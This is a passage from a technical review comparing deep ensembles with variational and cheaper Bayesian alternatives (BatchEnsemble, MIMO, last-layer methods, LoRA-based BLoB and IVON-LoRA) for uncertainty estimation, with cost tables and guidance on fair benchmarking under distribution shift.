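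They then trained ensembles of eight full-size networks with 27.5 million weights each. The ensemble beat its average member on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets in one benchmark. Four members gave about 85% of the gain from eight, close to the 86% that the 1/M rule predicts. On a rating scale built from comparisons between models, the members scored 1460 to 1514 and their ensemble scored 1552. The official single network, trained for 3.6 times as many steps as one member, scored 1575, but its lead over the ensemble is within the margin of error. The ensemble used about three times as many GPU-hours as the official network but, with its members trained in parallel, only 0.37 times the elapsed time.

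### How much of the old objection remains

In 2016, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raised the practical objections that variational training was difficult to implement and slow. IVON largely overcomes both problems for long runs on large datasets, provided the network has no batch normalisation. It has not made variational training dependable for small, short problems, where an engineer should expect to test several values of h0 and β2 on more than one seed.

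Their objection that the uncertainty depends on the quality of the approximation still stands, because every limitation of mean-field Gaussians applies to IVON. IVON's results are also compatible with the theorem that the predictions of very wide networks don't depend on the data, because the theorem describes the distribution with the best ELBO, and IVON can stop far from it.

The ResNet-20 run on CIFAR-10 illustrates this. Its λ and δ correspond to a prior with standard deviation 0.32, and any weight that does not affect the loss would have that same standard deviation at the best ELBO. But after 200,000 steps h still contains 13.5% of h0 = 0.5, which keeps σ at or below 0.017 for every weight whose estimated curvature is not negative on average. Each such weight then has a KL term of at least 2.4 nats. For 272,000 weights, that is 13 nats per training image, while guessing among the ten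 classes gives a loss of only 2.30 nats. The network therefore has a far worse ELBO than one that has learned nothing, even though it is accurate and well calibrated.

The slow update of h therefore seems to protect the network much as a small KL weight does, by keeping the distribution narrow. It also makes the width of the final distribution depend on h0 and the length of the run as well as the data. Anyone who plans to use the disagreement between IVON's samples should repeat the training with two or three values of h0 and check whether the ranking of uncertain inputs stays the same.

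## Cutting the cost by sharing weights or making fewer weights uncertain

Variational training with IVON takes only slightly more compute than ordinary training, but prediction still needs many forward passes. A deep ensemble of M networks needs fewer passes, but it requires M training runs and M sets of weights. Some variants reduce these requirements by sharing most of the weights between ensemble members, and others by treating only a small part of a network as uncertain. They differ in which requirements they reduce, and several also lose some of the disagreement between predictions that makes averaging useful.

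### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, proposed an ensemble whose members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Each member also has two short vectors of its own: r, with one number per input, and s, with one number per unit. A member's weight from input i to unit j is

Wᵢⱼ × rᵢ × sⱼ

If the shared weight is 0.5 and the two factors are 1.2 and 0.9, the member's weight is 0.54. The products rᵢ × sⱼ form a rank-1 matrix, which means that every row is a multiple of the same row. The program never has to build a member's full matrix, because it can scale the inputs, apply W and then scale the results:

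output = ((x ∘ r) W) ∘ s

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million shared weights, and each member adds 2,000 parameters. Five members therefore need 1.01 million parameters, compared with 5 million for a deep ensemble and 2 million for a mean-field Gaussian.

The saving in computation is much smaller, because every member still has to process every input. All members can run together as one large batch, which saves time if the device has spare capacity. Wen, Tran and Ba report that BatchEnsemble with four members makes predictions three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble. During training, the members can divide each minibatch between them, but then each member trains on only a fraction of the data per epoch. Repeating every example for every member avoids this but takes nearly as long as training separate networks. In the ResNet-18 test described earlier, BatchEnsemble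 took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 minutes for the deep ensemble.

Sharing W also restricts how the members can differ, because a member can rescale whole inputs and units but cannot change one connection independently. Suppose one member's weights from the first input to two units are 2 and 3 times those of another member. For every other input, the two multiples must then have the same 2:3 ratio, such as 4 and 6.

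*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* tested whether this leaves enough variety among the members. The table gives results for four-member ensembles of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Disagreement is measured as mutual information in nats, and the last column is for severely damaged images.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Disagreement | NLL, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – | 2.55 |
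| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 2.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 2.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 | 1.68 |

BatchEnsemble performed barely better than a single network, and its members made nearly the same predictions, even on damaged images. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weight vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Gillis and Trappenberg suggest that the gradients of the shared weights overwhelm the small differences between members.

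Other experiments were more favourable to BatchEnsemble. Wen, Tran and Ba found its accuracy and uncertainty estimates competitive with those of an ordinary ensemble, but they used wider networks and trained them three to five times as long. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data. One of their tests used Californian house prices and held back the data with the most extreme values of two inputs. On the held-back data, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had a root mean squared error of about 0.18, compared with about 0.54 for a single network.

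Disagreement rose much less in BatchEnsemble there, from 0.001 to 0.073, than in the deep ensemble, where it reached 0.386. The smaller rise is not necessarily a fault, because a root mean squared error of 0.18 corresponds to a variance of about 0.03, so both methods overstated the average uncertainty, the deep ensemble by more. But the deep ensemble still had the better NLL, so its extra variance may have been concentrated where the errors were larger.

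BatchEnsemble can work, but it does not reliably behave like an ensemble. If its members almost always predict the same class, the user runs several members but gets roughly the predictions of one.

### Several networks inside one

Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, fitted the whole ensemble into one network that runs once for each test image. In their method, MIMO (multi-input multi-output), the first layer takes M images side by side and the last layer makes M predictions. During training, the M images are different random examples, and each output is trained to classify its own image. At prediction time, the user feeds in M copies of the same image and averages the M outputs.

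The method relies on spare capacity in the network. Other researchers had removed 70–80% of the connections in trained networks without losing accuracy, which suggests that one network has room for three or four smaller ones. Each output learns to ignore images meant for the other outputs, because they don't help it predict its own label, and so separate subnetworks form. Havasi and colleagues confirmed this by changing one input at a time and found that almost all of the network's internal values responded to only one input.

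In a wide image classifier with 36.5 million weights, using three subnetworks adds only 864 weights to the first layer and about 12,800 to the last. The subnetworks disagreed with each other as much as separately trained networks did. They disagreed more than the members of a BatchEnsemble, and much more than the output layers of a network with several output layers on shared features, whose predictions were nearly identical.

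The network's capacity limits how many subnetworks it can hold. As M grows, each subnetwork becomes less accurate, and at some point averaging their predictions no longer makes up for it. Havasi and colleagues had this problem on ImageNet with only two subnetworks. They reduced it by sometimes giving both inputs the same image in training, so that the subnetworks could share features. MIMO therefore suits a network that is large for its task, since a small network that already underfits the data lacks the capacity for a second subnetwork.

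### Snapshots and distillation

Snapshot ensembles, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduce training time by collecting every member from a single run. In each cycle, the learning rate falls towards zero, the program saves a copy of the weights, and the learning rate jumps back up to push the network towards another solution. Five cycles give five members in about the time it takes to train one network. The user still has to store all five and run each one for every prediction.

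The members are usually less varied than separately trained ones because, according to Gillis and Trappenberg, they typically stay in the same low-loss region. Fort and colleagues found that networks from a single run disagreed only 40% as much as networks from separate starts. The schedule also does not suit Transformers that need a learning rate with a warm-up and a steady decline, as Wen, Tran and Ba point out.

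Distillation saves prediction time. The engineer first trains an ordinary ensemble and then trains one more network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. If p̄ₖ is the ensemble's probability for class k and qₖ is the student's, the loss is

−Σ p̄ₖ log qₖ

The total is M + 1 training runs, but the finished system stores one network and makes one pass.

A student trained this way loses the disagreement score. In the seedling example from the introduction, the ensemble gave the same average for the photograph under an unfamiliar lamp and the hopelessly blurred one, although its members disagreed only about the first. The student has the same target for both, so its output can't distinguish a shortage of data from noise. It also learns to match the ensemble only on the images used for distillation. If those are all ordinary photographs, they include few cases where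 the ensemble was uncertain, and training doesn't ensure that the student will match the ensemble's uncertainty on unusual ones.

### Variational networks with uncertain factors

The vectors r and s can also reduce the memory a variational network needs, as Dusenberry and colleagues proposed in 2020. Every weight in the shared matrix W is a single number, and only the factors in r and s have distributions. For the 1,000 × 1,000 layer, the network stores a million weights plus a mean and a standard deviation for each of 2,000 factors, or 1.004 million numbers in all.

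The more important benefit is a much smaller KL term. In the earlier example, a million uncertain weights had a KL term of 36 nats per training example. If each of 2,000 factors adds as much as one of those weights, the total is 0.07 nats per example. The full ELBO then no longer pushes the network towards ignoring the data, so there is less need to down-weight the KL term.

The noise is crude because each weight sample strengthens or weakens all the connections from one input, or all those into one unit, together. The method therefore cannot represent uncertainty about one particular connection alone. A single Gaussian over the factors also covers only the region around one solution, so Dusenberry and colleagues allowed a mixture of several Gaussians, which combines the method with BatchEnsemble.

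Havasi and colleagues say that BatchEnsemble and its extensions, including this one, usually take 4 to 10 forward passes. Deep ensembles take a similar number, whereas many experiments with full variational networks use 64 or 128 samples.

### Uncertainty in the last layer only

A variational last layer makes even fewer weights uncertain. The earlier layers use a single value for each weight and turn an input x into a list of features h(x). Only the last layer's weights, which combine these features into the output, have a distribution.

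This makes prediction cheap because the expensive part of the network runs once. In regression, the average over the last layer even has an exact formula. If the output weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the noise variance is v, the prediction has

mean = μ · h(x)  and  variance = h(x)ᵀ Σ h(x) + v

Suppose there are two features with values 1 and 2, and their weights have means 0.5 and 0.3 and independent variances 0.01 and 0.04. If the noise variance v is 0.10, the predicted mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 and the predicted variance is 1² × 0.01 + 2² × 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.27, with no sampling needed. Harrison and colleagues' 2024 version, which Gillis and Trappenberg describe, also uses such formulas in training, so its gradients have none of the noise from sampling weights that makes ordinary variational training difficult.

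Classification has no exact formula for the averaged probabilities, but sampling takes little compute when only the last layer changes. In a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the last layer has 2.05 million weights, and one full pass takes about 4 billion multiplications. A hundred samples of the last layer add about 5% to that. Storing a standard deviation for each of these weights adds 8% to the network's storage.

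A last-layer method does not account for uncertainty about the features. Two inputs with the same features always get the same prediction and variance, however different they look. If the greenhouse lamp makes barley produce the features of a typical wheat plant, the method confidently predicts wheat, because the last layer was trained on thousands of such features, all labelled wheat, and its distribution is therefore narrow. Separately trained networks might have learned other features, some of which the lamp does not affect, and their disagreement would reveal the problem.

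One remedy is to constrain the rest of the network so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in feature space. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, one such method, SNGP, matches the calibration of deep ensembles with about as much computation as one forward pass. They add that the reliability of such single-pass methods depends on the network's design and training details.

Making only the last layer uncertain may be enough for some problems. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic. They compared IVON, which makes all weights uncertain, with a Laplace approximation of the last layer. With both methods, the disagreement term fell sharply when the model moved from memorising examples to solving new ones. When the researchers added errors to the examples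 in the input, disagreement rose more with the last-layer method. These results are weak evidence about photographs or text, but they show that a last-layer method can detect a change in what the network has learned.

### Adapters for large language models

Keeping five full copies of a large language model is rarely practical. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so five copies take 70 GB for the weights alone. Most users fine-tune an existing model, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction.

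For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices. B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The layer then uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

where α is a fixed scaling factor and the rank r is often 8. With m = n = 4,096, the original matrix has 16.8 million weights. The adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the model's output is unchanged when training begins.

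An ensemble of adapters stores the base model once and trains M adapters on it. Five adapters for this layer have 327,680 weights in total, 2% of the number in the original matrix. Prediction takes no less compute than with a full ensemble, because each adapter changes the model's activations and so needs its own pass through all the layers.

Adapters are also small enough that memory is no longer an obstacle to variational training. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model using adapters with 4.48 million weights in total. Training with Adam takes four 32-bit numbers per weight, or 72 MB for the adapters, compared with 14 GB for the frozen model. Even if variational training doubles the 72 MB, total memory use barely changes.

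### BLoB and ensembles of adapters

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adapts Bayes by Backprop to LoRA. It gives each weight in A a mean and a standard deviation, and keeps a single value for each weight in B. For the layer described above, this takes 98,304 numbers, 1.5 times as many as an ordinary adapter.

There are two reasons to keep B deterministic. First, B starts at zero, so the noise in A initially has no effect on the output, and its effect grows only as training changes B. If B were noisy too, the product of two random matrices would disturb the model from the first step. Second, a deterministic B gives useful correlations between weights. Each weight in the product is a sum of terms Bᵢₖ × Aₖⱼ, so all the weights from input j depend on the same few random numbers and are correlated, even though the entries of A are independent. Weights from different inputs remain independent.

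Wang and colleagues also changed the parameterization of σ, which grows very slowly from a small starting value in Bayes by Backprop. BLoB trains a parameter G and sets σ = G². At σ = 0.01, under plain gradient descent, the KL term then raises σ about 400 times as fast as in Bayes by Backprop. BLoB also uses a version of Flipout for the adapter and reweights the KL term.

They tested the method on Llama-2 7B, a 2023 language model, with six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions about common sense and elementary science. The table gives averages over the six sets.

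| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 77.7% | 18.1% | 1.53 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 77.3% | 19.3% | 1.48 |
| Bayes by Backprop on A | 75.6% | 15.2% | 1.06 |
| Laplace approximation after training | 76.8% | 11.8% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, weights at their means | 78.7% | 12.1% | 0.69 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 77.6% | 5.1% | 0.53 |

The ensemble hardly improved on a single adapter. Adapters that share a base model tend to be too alike, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expected, but Wang and colleagues also put the ensemble at a disadvantage by averaging the members' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) instead of the probabilities. If one member gives an answer a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.20, the average probability is 0.60, but averaging the logits gives 0.83, so most of the first member's overconfidence remains. Averaging the probabilities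 is therefore the better choice for an ensemble of adapters.

The ensemble's scores on one of the six tasks are also uncertain, because they and the scores of a single adapter trained with weight decay are swapped between two of the paper's tables. Correcting this would lower the ensemble's average NLL only to 1.43.

The ensemble did better under dataset shift. Wang and colleagues took the models trained on elementary science questions and tested them on college chemistry and physics. The ensemble's NLL was 1.28 on chemistry and 1.39 on physics, compared with 1.38 and 1.46 for BLoB and 1.56 and 1.66 for a single adapter. It achieved this with three passes to BLoB's ten. BLoB was better on questions closer to the training data.

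### IVON-LoRA

IVON can train an adapter directly, with distributions over both A and B. Its developers first tested this in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), on Llama-2 7B and the same six tasks. They report an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for AdamW, and an ECE of 17.2%, compared with 21.8%. These results use the means of the weights, so each prediction needs only one forward pass.

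An ECE of 17.2% is still poor. Averaging ten samples lowered it to 10.6% and reduced NLL from 1.60 to 1.11, but accuracy fell to 77.8%. SWAG had a much better average NLL of 0.60. The difference comes mainly from two sets of questions about ambiguous pronouns, where IVON's NLL stayed above 2. On the other four tasks, its NLL was as good as SWAG's or better. IVON clearly improved accuracy here, but the evidence that it improved the predicted probabilities is mixed.

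The paper's results are not comparable with those for BLoB, because ordinary adapters had an average NLL of 2.24 in one study and 1.53 in the other, on the same model and tasks. A later paper by the same group, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), compares the two methods directly on Llama-3.2-3B. It also adds a step after IVON training that sets to zero the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variance.

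| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Laplace approximation after training | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| BLoB, weights at their means | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, weights at their means | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |

IVON-LoRA was more accurate, but BLoB gave better probabilities. Sampling lowered BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points but hardly changed IVON-LoRA's. On college-level questions in five subjects, their average NLLs were almost equal, at 1.27 for IVON-LoRA and 1.29 for BLoB, compared with 2.16 for AdamW.

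A user can also change the width of IVON's distribution after training. Multiplying every variance by a number between 0 and 1 gives results between those of using only the mean weights and those of sampling from the full distribution. In the 2024 experiments, a wider distribution generally lowered NLL but raised the error rate. Changing the width takes no retraining, so it is worth tuning on validation data.

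### Training time and memory

Lin and colleagues measured the computing resources that several adapter methods used on one of the pronoun tasks. All figures are multiples of those for one ordinary adapter.

| | Training time | Peak training memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints from one run | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Three separate adapters | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bayes by Backprop, four samples | 4.19 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
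| BLoB, four samples | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| *Bayesian-LoRA*, four samples | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.8 |

Separate adapters need three times the memory only if all three train at once, each with its own copy of the base model. Training them one after another takes no more memory than training one. The prediction times depend on the software as well as the method, since four samples take from 2.8 to 6.3 times as long as one pass.

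IVON-LoRA is not in this comparison, but its developers timed its training separately. On Llama-2 7B, sampling and updating the weights took 2.8 milliseconds per step, compared with 316 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes, so the extra time is less than 1%. The developers suggest using the smallest λ that still trains stably.

None of these papers compares an ensemble of adapters, BLoB and IVON-LoRA with equal computation. The BLoB experiments come closest, but three adapters took about 2.7 times as much training computation as BLoB by the measurements above, while BLoB with ten samples took more than three times as many passes to make a prediction. BLoB therefore needs less total computation in a system that retrains often and answers few questions, but more in a busy service.

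### Newer adapters and a simple baseline

*Bayesian-LoRA* makes far fewer quantities uncertain than BLoB. For each of A and B, it learns a distribution over a small matrix, 9 × 9 in the main experiments, and projects samples from it up to the size of the adapter. On the six tasks for Llama-2 7B, its average NLL was 0.56 with four samples, close to BLoB's 0.53 with ten. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one and reduces overconfidence on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the distribution.

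Other recent designs change which part of the adapter is random. *BaLoRA* (2026) adds input-dependent variance to one of the adapter's two matrices, and the user can switch it off when speed matters more than uncertainty. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) switches whole ranks of the adapter on and off at random and averages ten such samples. The paper also compares this method with TFB, which makes a trained adapter Bayesian without further gradient training.

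These methods are only worth using if they beat temperature scaling of one ordinary adapter, which is much simpler and adds no passes. In Lin and colleagues' table, temperature scaling reduced the average NLL on the six tasks from 1.42 to 0.60 and ECE from 18.0% to 6.4%. This NLL reduction is about nine-tenths of BLoB's in the same table. In their tests on computer science, engineering, law and health questions, temperature scaling had an average NLL of 1.41, compared with 1.79 for BLoB and 1.28 for *Bayesian-LoRA*. Neither the BLoB paper nor the two on IVON-LoRA include temperature scaling among their main baselines, so they make the benefit of weight uncertainty look larger than it is.

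Temperature scaling helped little on mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-14B solved step by step. It lowered NLL only from 2.17 to 1.96, while BLoB reached 1.21 and *Bayesian-LoRA* reached 0.51. However, BLoB also reduced accuracy from 49.8% to 47.2%. Temperature scaling also provides no disagreement score. Still, it takes only minutes, so when fine-tuning a language model it makes sense to fit a temperature to one ordinary adapter before trying methods that need several adapters or samples.

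The table below lists the costs of all these methods. Storage is what the finished system needs beyond one ordinary network or, in the last three rows, beyond the frozen base model. Training cost is measured in ordinary training runs and excludes tuning.

| Method | Extra storage | Training cost | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M − 1 networks | M | M |
| BatchEnsemble | Two vectors per member and layer | Up to about M | M, in one batch |
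| MIMO | Wider first and last layers | About 1 | 1 |
| Snapshots | M − 1 networks | About 1 | M |
| Distilled ensemble | None | M + 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | One network | About 1 to 4 | S |
| Rank-1 distribution | Means and standard deviations of two vectors per layer | About 1 to 4 | S, usually 4 to 10 |
| Variational last layer | Standard deviations of the last layer | About 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of adapters | M adapters | M | M |
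| BLoB | 1.5 adapters | 1.1 | 1 with the means, or S |
| IVON-LoRA | Two adapters | 1.01 | 1 with the means, or S |

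## Comparing the two methods on the same task and budget

Only a direct comparison can show which method predicts better with the same resources, and the result depends heavily on what the researchers hold fixed. For example, when an ensemble of ten networks is compared with one variational network that averages predictions over 128 weight samples, the ensemble usually uses more compute for training but less for prediction.

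### Rules for a fair test

1. Use the same architecture, data and likelihood for both methods. If variational training requires a change to the network, such as removing batch normalisation, train an ensemble of the changed network as well.
2. Set the budget before training. Equalise total training cost, including tuning, if the system will retrain often. Equalise forward passes per prediction if it will answer many queries.
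3. Give both methods the same number of tuning trials, and choose settings by the validation NLL of the averaged prediction.
4. Repeat the comparison with at least five random seeds and report every run, including those that fail.
5. Test on ordinary data and on the kinds of shift the system is likely to meet, with separate results for mild and severe shift.
6. Report NLL and the Brier score before and after temperature scaling. Fit the temperature on ordinary validation data, because a user rarely has labels for shifted data.
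7. Include one ordinary network with temperature scaling as a baseline.

Suppose the training budget is ten ordinary runs, and each method gets 20 tuning trials, each a tenth the length of a full run. The ensemble's trials use the compute of two ordinary runs, which leaves enough to train eight members. If variational training takes twice as much compute, its trials use four runs' worth, and the remaining six are enough to train three variational networks, whose predictions the engineer can average. Comparing eight ensemble members with a single variational network would leave four runs' worth of the variational budget unused.

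The rule on temperature scaling comes from Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They argue that comparing NLLs without it can produce almost any ranking, because some models score worse only because of a badly chosen temperature, which a user could correct in minutes. On CIFAR-10, a single ordinary network matched variational inference on three of four architectures once both had their best temperature. To avoid holding back training data, they split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on one half and evaluated on the other, then swapped the halves. They did this for five random splits and averaged the results.

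Some popular measures, such as the area under the ROC curve for detecting a model's own mistakes, cannot be used to rank two models. Suppose model A misclassifies 10 of 1,000 photographs, all with high confidence, and model B makes the same 10 mistakes but also misclassifies 90 blurred photographs with low confidence. B scores much better on this measure because most of its mistakes are easy to detect, yet A is the better classifier. Ashukha and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy after both models have rejected the same number of inputs. With no rejections, A is right 99% of the time and B 90%, but after each rejects its 90 least certain photographs, both have 10 errors left among 910.

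### The deep ensemble equivalent

A difference of 0.02 in NLL may be large on one dataset and trivial on another. Ashukha and colleagues therefore express a method's performance as the size of the deep ensemble that would match it. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method with k samples is the smallest M for which

NLL of an ensemble of M ≤ NLL of the method with k samples

where both NLLs are averages over repeated runs, after temperature scaling. M need not be a whole number, because they interpolate linearly between ensemble sizes.

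Their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet make a good example:

| Members or weight samples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, NLL | 0.935 | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
| Mean-field Gaussian, NLL | 0.957 | 0.927 | 0.923 | 0.920 |

With 50 weight samples, the variational network has an NLL of 0.920, which lies between that of one ordinary network (0.935) and that of an ensemble of two (about 0.865 by the 1/M rule). Interpolating between these gives an equivalent ensemble size of 1 + (0.935 − 0.920)/(0.935 − 0.865) = 1.2, the same figure that Ashukha and colleagues report. Fifty forward passes through the variational network therefore gave the same NLL as 1.2 passes through ordinary ones.

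The equivalents were somewhat higher on smaller images:

| Network | CIFAR-10, 5 samples | CIFAR-10, 100 samples | CIFAR-100, 5 samples | CIFAR-100, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-164 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Ensembles clearly win on prediction compute, since five members beat 100 weight samples in every row. The methods are closer on training compute. For the last three networks, the variational versions had 300 epochs of ordinary training followed by 100 variational epochs, while each ensemble member had 300 epochs. If a variational epoch takes twice as long as an ordinary one, training a variational network takes as long as training about 1.7 ensemble members, and the result is equivalent to an ensemble of 1.3 to 2.4 members.

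The study used the same design and prior for both methods, but its variational training recipe kept the weight distributions narrow. On ImageNet, σ started at 0.0025 and most of the KL term had a weight of only 0.001. The KL weights on CIFAR were smaller still. These low ensemble equivalents may therefore be due as much to the recipe as to the mean-field Gaussian. A ResNet-20 trained with IVON was equivalent to an ensemble of two or three members.

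Ashukha and colleagues also tested a baseline that needs no Bayesian training, averaging one ordinary network's predictions over 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each ImageNet photograph. Its NLL was 0.805, the same as for an ensemble of ten networks without crops. The variational network also scored 0.805 when each of its 50 weight samples received a different crop, so sampling the weights gave no measurable improvement over using crops alone. An ensemble of 50 networks with crops reached 0.739. Any comparison that allows a variational network dozens of passes per image should include this baseline.

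The equivalent also depends on how well the reference ensemble was trained. On CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots of a WideResNet matched an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect the ensemble's members had not trained for long enough. They also tested only ordinary images, so their results don't show how the methods compare under distribution shift.

### Digits, photographs and advertisements under shift

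In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods under dataset shift. They tuned every method by validation log-likelihood, except on ImageNet, and then tested on data that became steadily less like the training set.

On handwritten digits, both methods used the small LeNet design and trained for 20 epochs. The ensemble had ten members, and the variational network averaged 300 weight samples. The variational network was the least accurate method in the study on ordinary digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin on digits rotated or shifted sideways by large amounts.

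Low confidence may explain part of this reversal. A model whose average confidence is 70% is underconfident when it is right 90% of the time, but well calibrated once shift has reduced its accuracy to 70%. It can therefore become better calibrated than a more confident model even if its confidence does not respond to the shift. Yet the variational network's predictions also had higher entropy on images of letters, and it was the most accurate method on the predictions it made with high confidence. A uniform reduction in confidence would not produce that accuracy, so the network's confidence partly reflected which inputs were unfamiliar.

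For CIFAR-10, the researchers had to rebuild the ResNet-20 to make variational training work. They made only one layer in each residual branch variational, removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function, learned the prior's scale from the data and tuned the starting values carefully. The ensemble kept the original design. The test set came in 80 damaged versions, covering 16 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The table gives quartiles of the Brier score (summed over classes) across these versions, so the right-hand column describes the more harmful ones.

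| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| Variational network, S = 128 | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| Deep ensemble, M = 10 | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 |

The ensemble did better throughout, but its lead over the variational network shrank from 0.085 to 0.032 as the damage worsened. As a rough estimate from the 1/M rule, the variational network was equivalent to less than one ensemble member at the lower quartile, about two at the median and about four at the upper quartile. As with the digits, variational training helped most where accuracy had fallen furthest.

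The two networks had different designs, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the training method. Testing an ensemble of rebuilt networks would have settled this.

On ImageNet, Ovadia and colleagues made only the last layer variational. Its median Brier score under shift was 0.766, worse than the 0.733 of an ordinary network and the 0.667 of the ensemble. On newsgroup messages, the confident predictions of a last-layer version were also less accurate than those of an ordinary network, and the ensemble again did best.

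The variational network did worst on Criteo, a dataset of 37 million online advertisements labelled by whether the user clicked. To simulate shift, the researchers replaced a growing share of the categorical inputs with random values. The median NLL was 7.48 for the variational network, 0.79 for an ordinary network and 0.55 for the ensemble.

The variational network's scores were identical at all three quartiles, so its predictions did not depend on how many inputs were random. The scores also match those of a model that always predicts "no click" with near certainty. Such a model's Brier score is twice the share of clicks, so 0.512 implies a share of 25.6%, close to the roughly 25% in the data. Its ECE should equal the share of clicks, and the measured ECE was 0.254. A model that ignored its inputs but gave every advertisement a 25.6% chance of a click would have an NLL of 0.57. The Criteo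 network was therefore much worse than one that had learned only the overall click rate. This looks like a failed training run, so it is poor evidence about how well a mean-field Gaussian can approximate the posterior.

### When the model changes along with the method

Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner (2018) argue in *Neural Network Ensembles and Variational Inference Revisited* that the original deep ensemble experiments had a similar flaw, because they changed the model and the inference method at the same time. When they held the model fixed, variational inference did better than the ensemble, and an ensemble of variational networks did better still. This fits the regression results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, where giving the network a variance output improved NLL far more than averaging did. A rival method without that output would start at a disadvantage unrelated to how it treats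 the weights.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) compared a larger set of methods, mostly on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring distribution shift. For example, a classifier of animal photographs is tested on pictures from cameras in new places. Ensembles were generally more useful on these large tasks than on small regression datasets. The exception was fine-tuned language models, for which ensembling did not help and making the last layer variational gave much better accuracy.

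The running times in this study show why the budget matters. With one ordinary training run as the unit, they were:

| | Poverty from satellite images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 5 | 5 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 5.7 | about 5 |
| Rank-1 distribution | 3.9 | about 4 |
| IVON, early version | 2.8 | about 3 |

A single network trained by Bayes by Backprop took at least as long to train as a five-member ensemble, partly because the variational methods could not use mixed precision, which speeds up training by doing some arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. These timings are out of date for IVON, because its later version took at most about 1.2 times as long as AdamW.

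The study also found that batch normalisation can distort a test under distribution shift. On microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, networks that normalised with statistics stored during training lost much of their accuracy on an unfamiliar hospital. When they used statistics from the current test batch instead, the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals disappeared. Variational networks often have no batch normalisation, whereas ensemble members usually keep it. Unless both methods handle batch normalisation the same way, a test under shift may mainly measure its effect.

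On the Boston house prices, changing the score can reverse the ranking. Calibration error here is the average gap between the nominal and actual coverage of the predicted intervals.

| | NLL | Mean squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 2.64 | 10.7 | 0.036 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.48 | 7.7 | 0.033 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.33 | 6.0 | 0.099 |
| Several Bayes by Backprop networks | 2.53 | 7.2 | 0.172 |

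The ensemble had the best NLL and the smallest errors, but its intervals were too wide, so it looks worse than a single network when judged only on calibration. Averaging several variational networks widened the intervals further and gave a slightly worse NLL than using one.

### Energies of atoms and molecules

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms because quantum-mechanical calculations take far longer. They also need to know which predictions are unreliable, so that they can run the full calculation for those. Farris and colleagues compared both methods on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and 7,165 small organic molecules. They also trained on a fifth of the titanium dioxide data.

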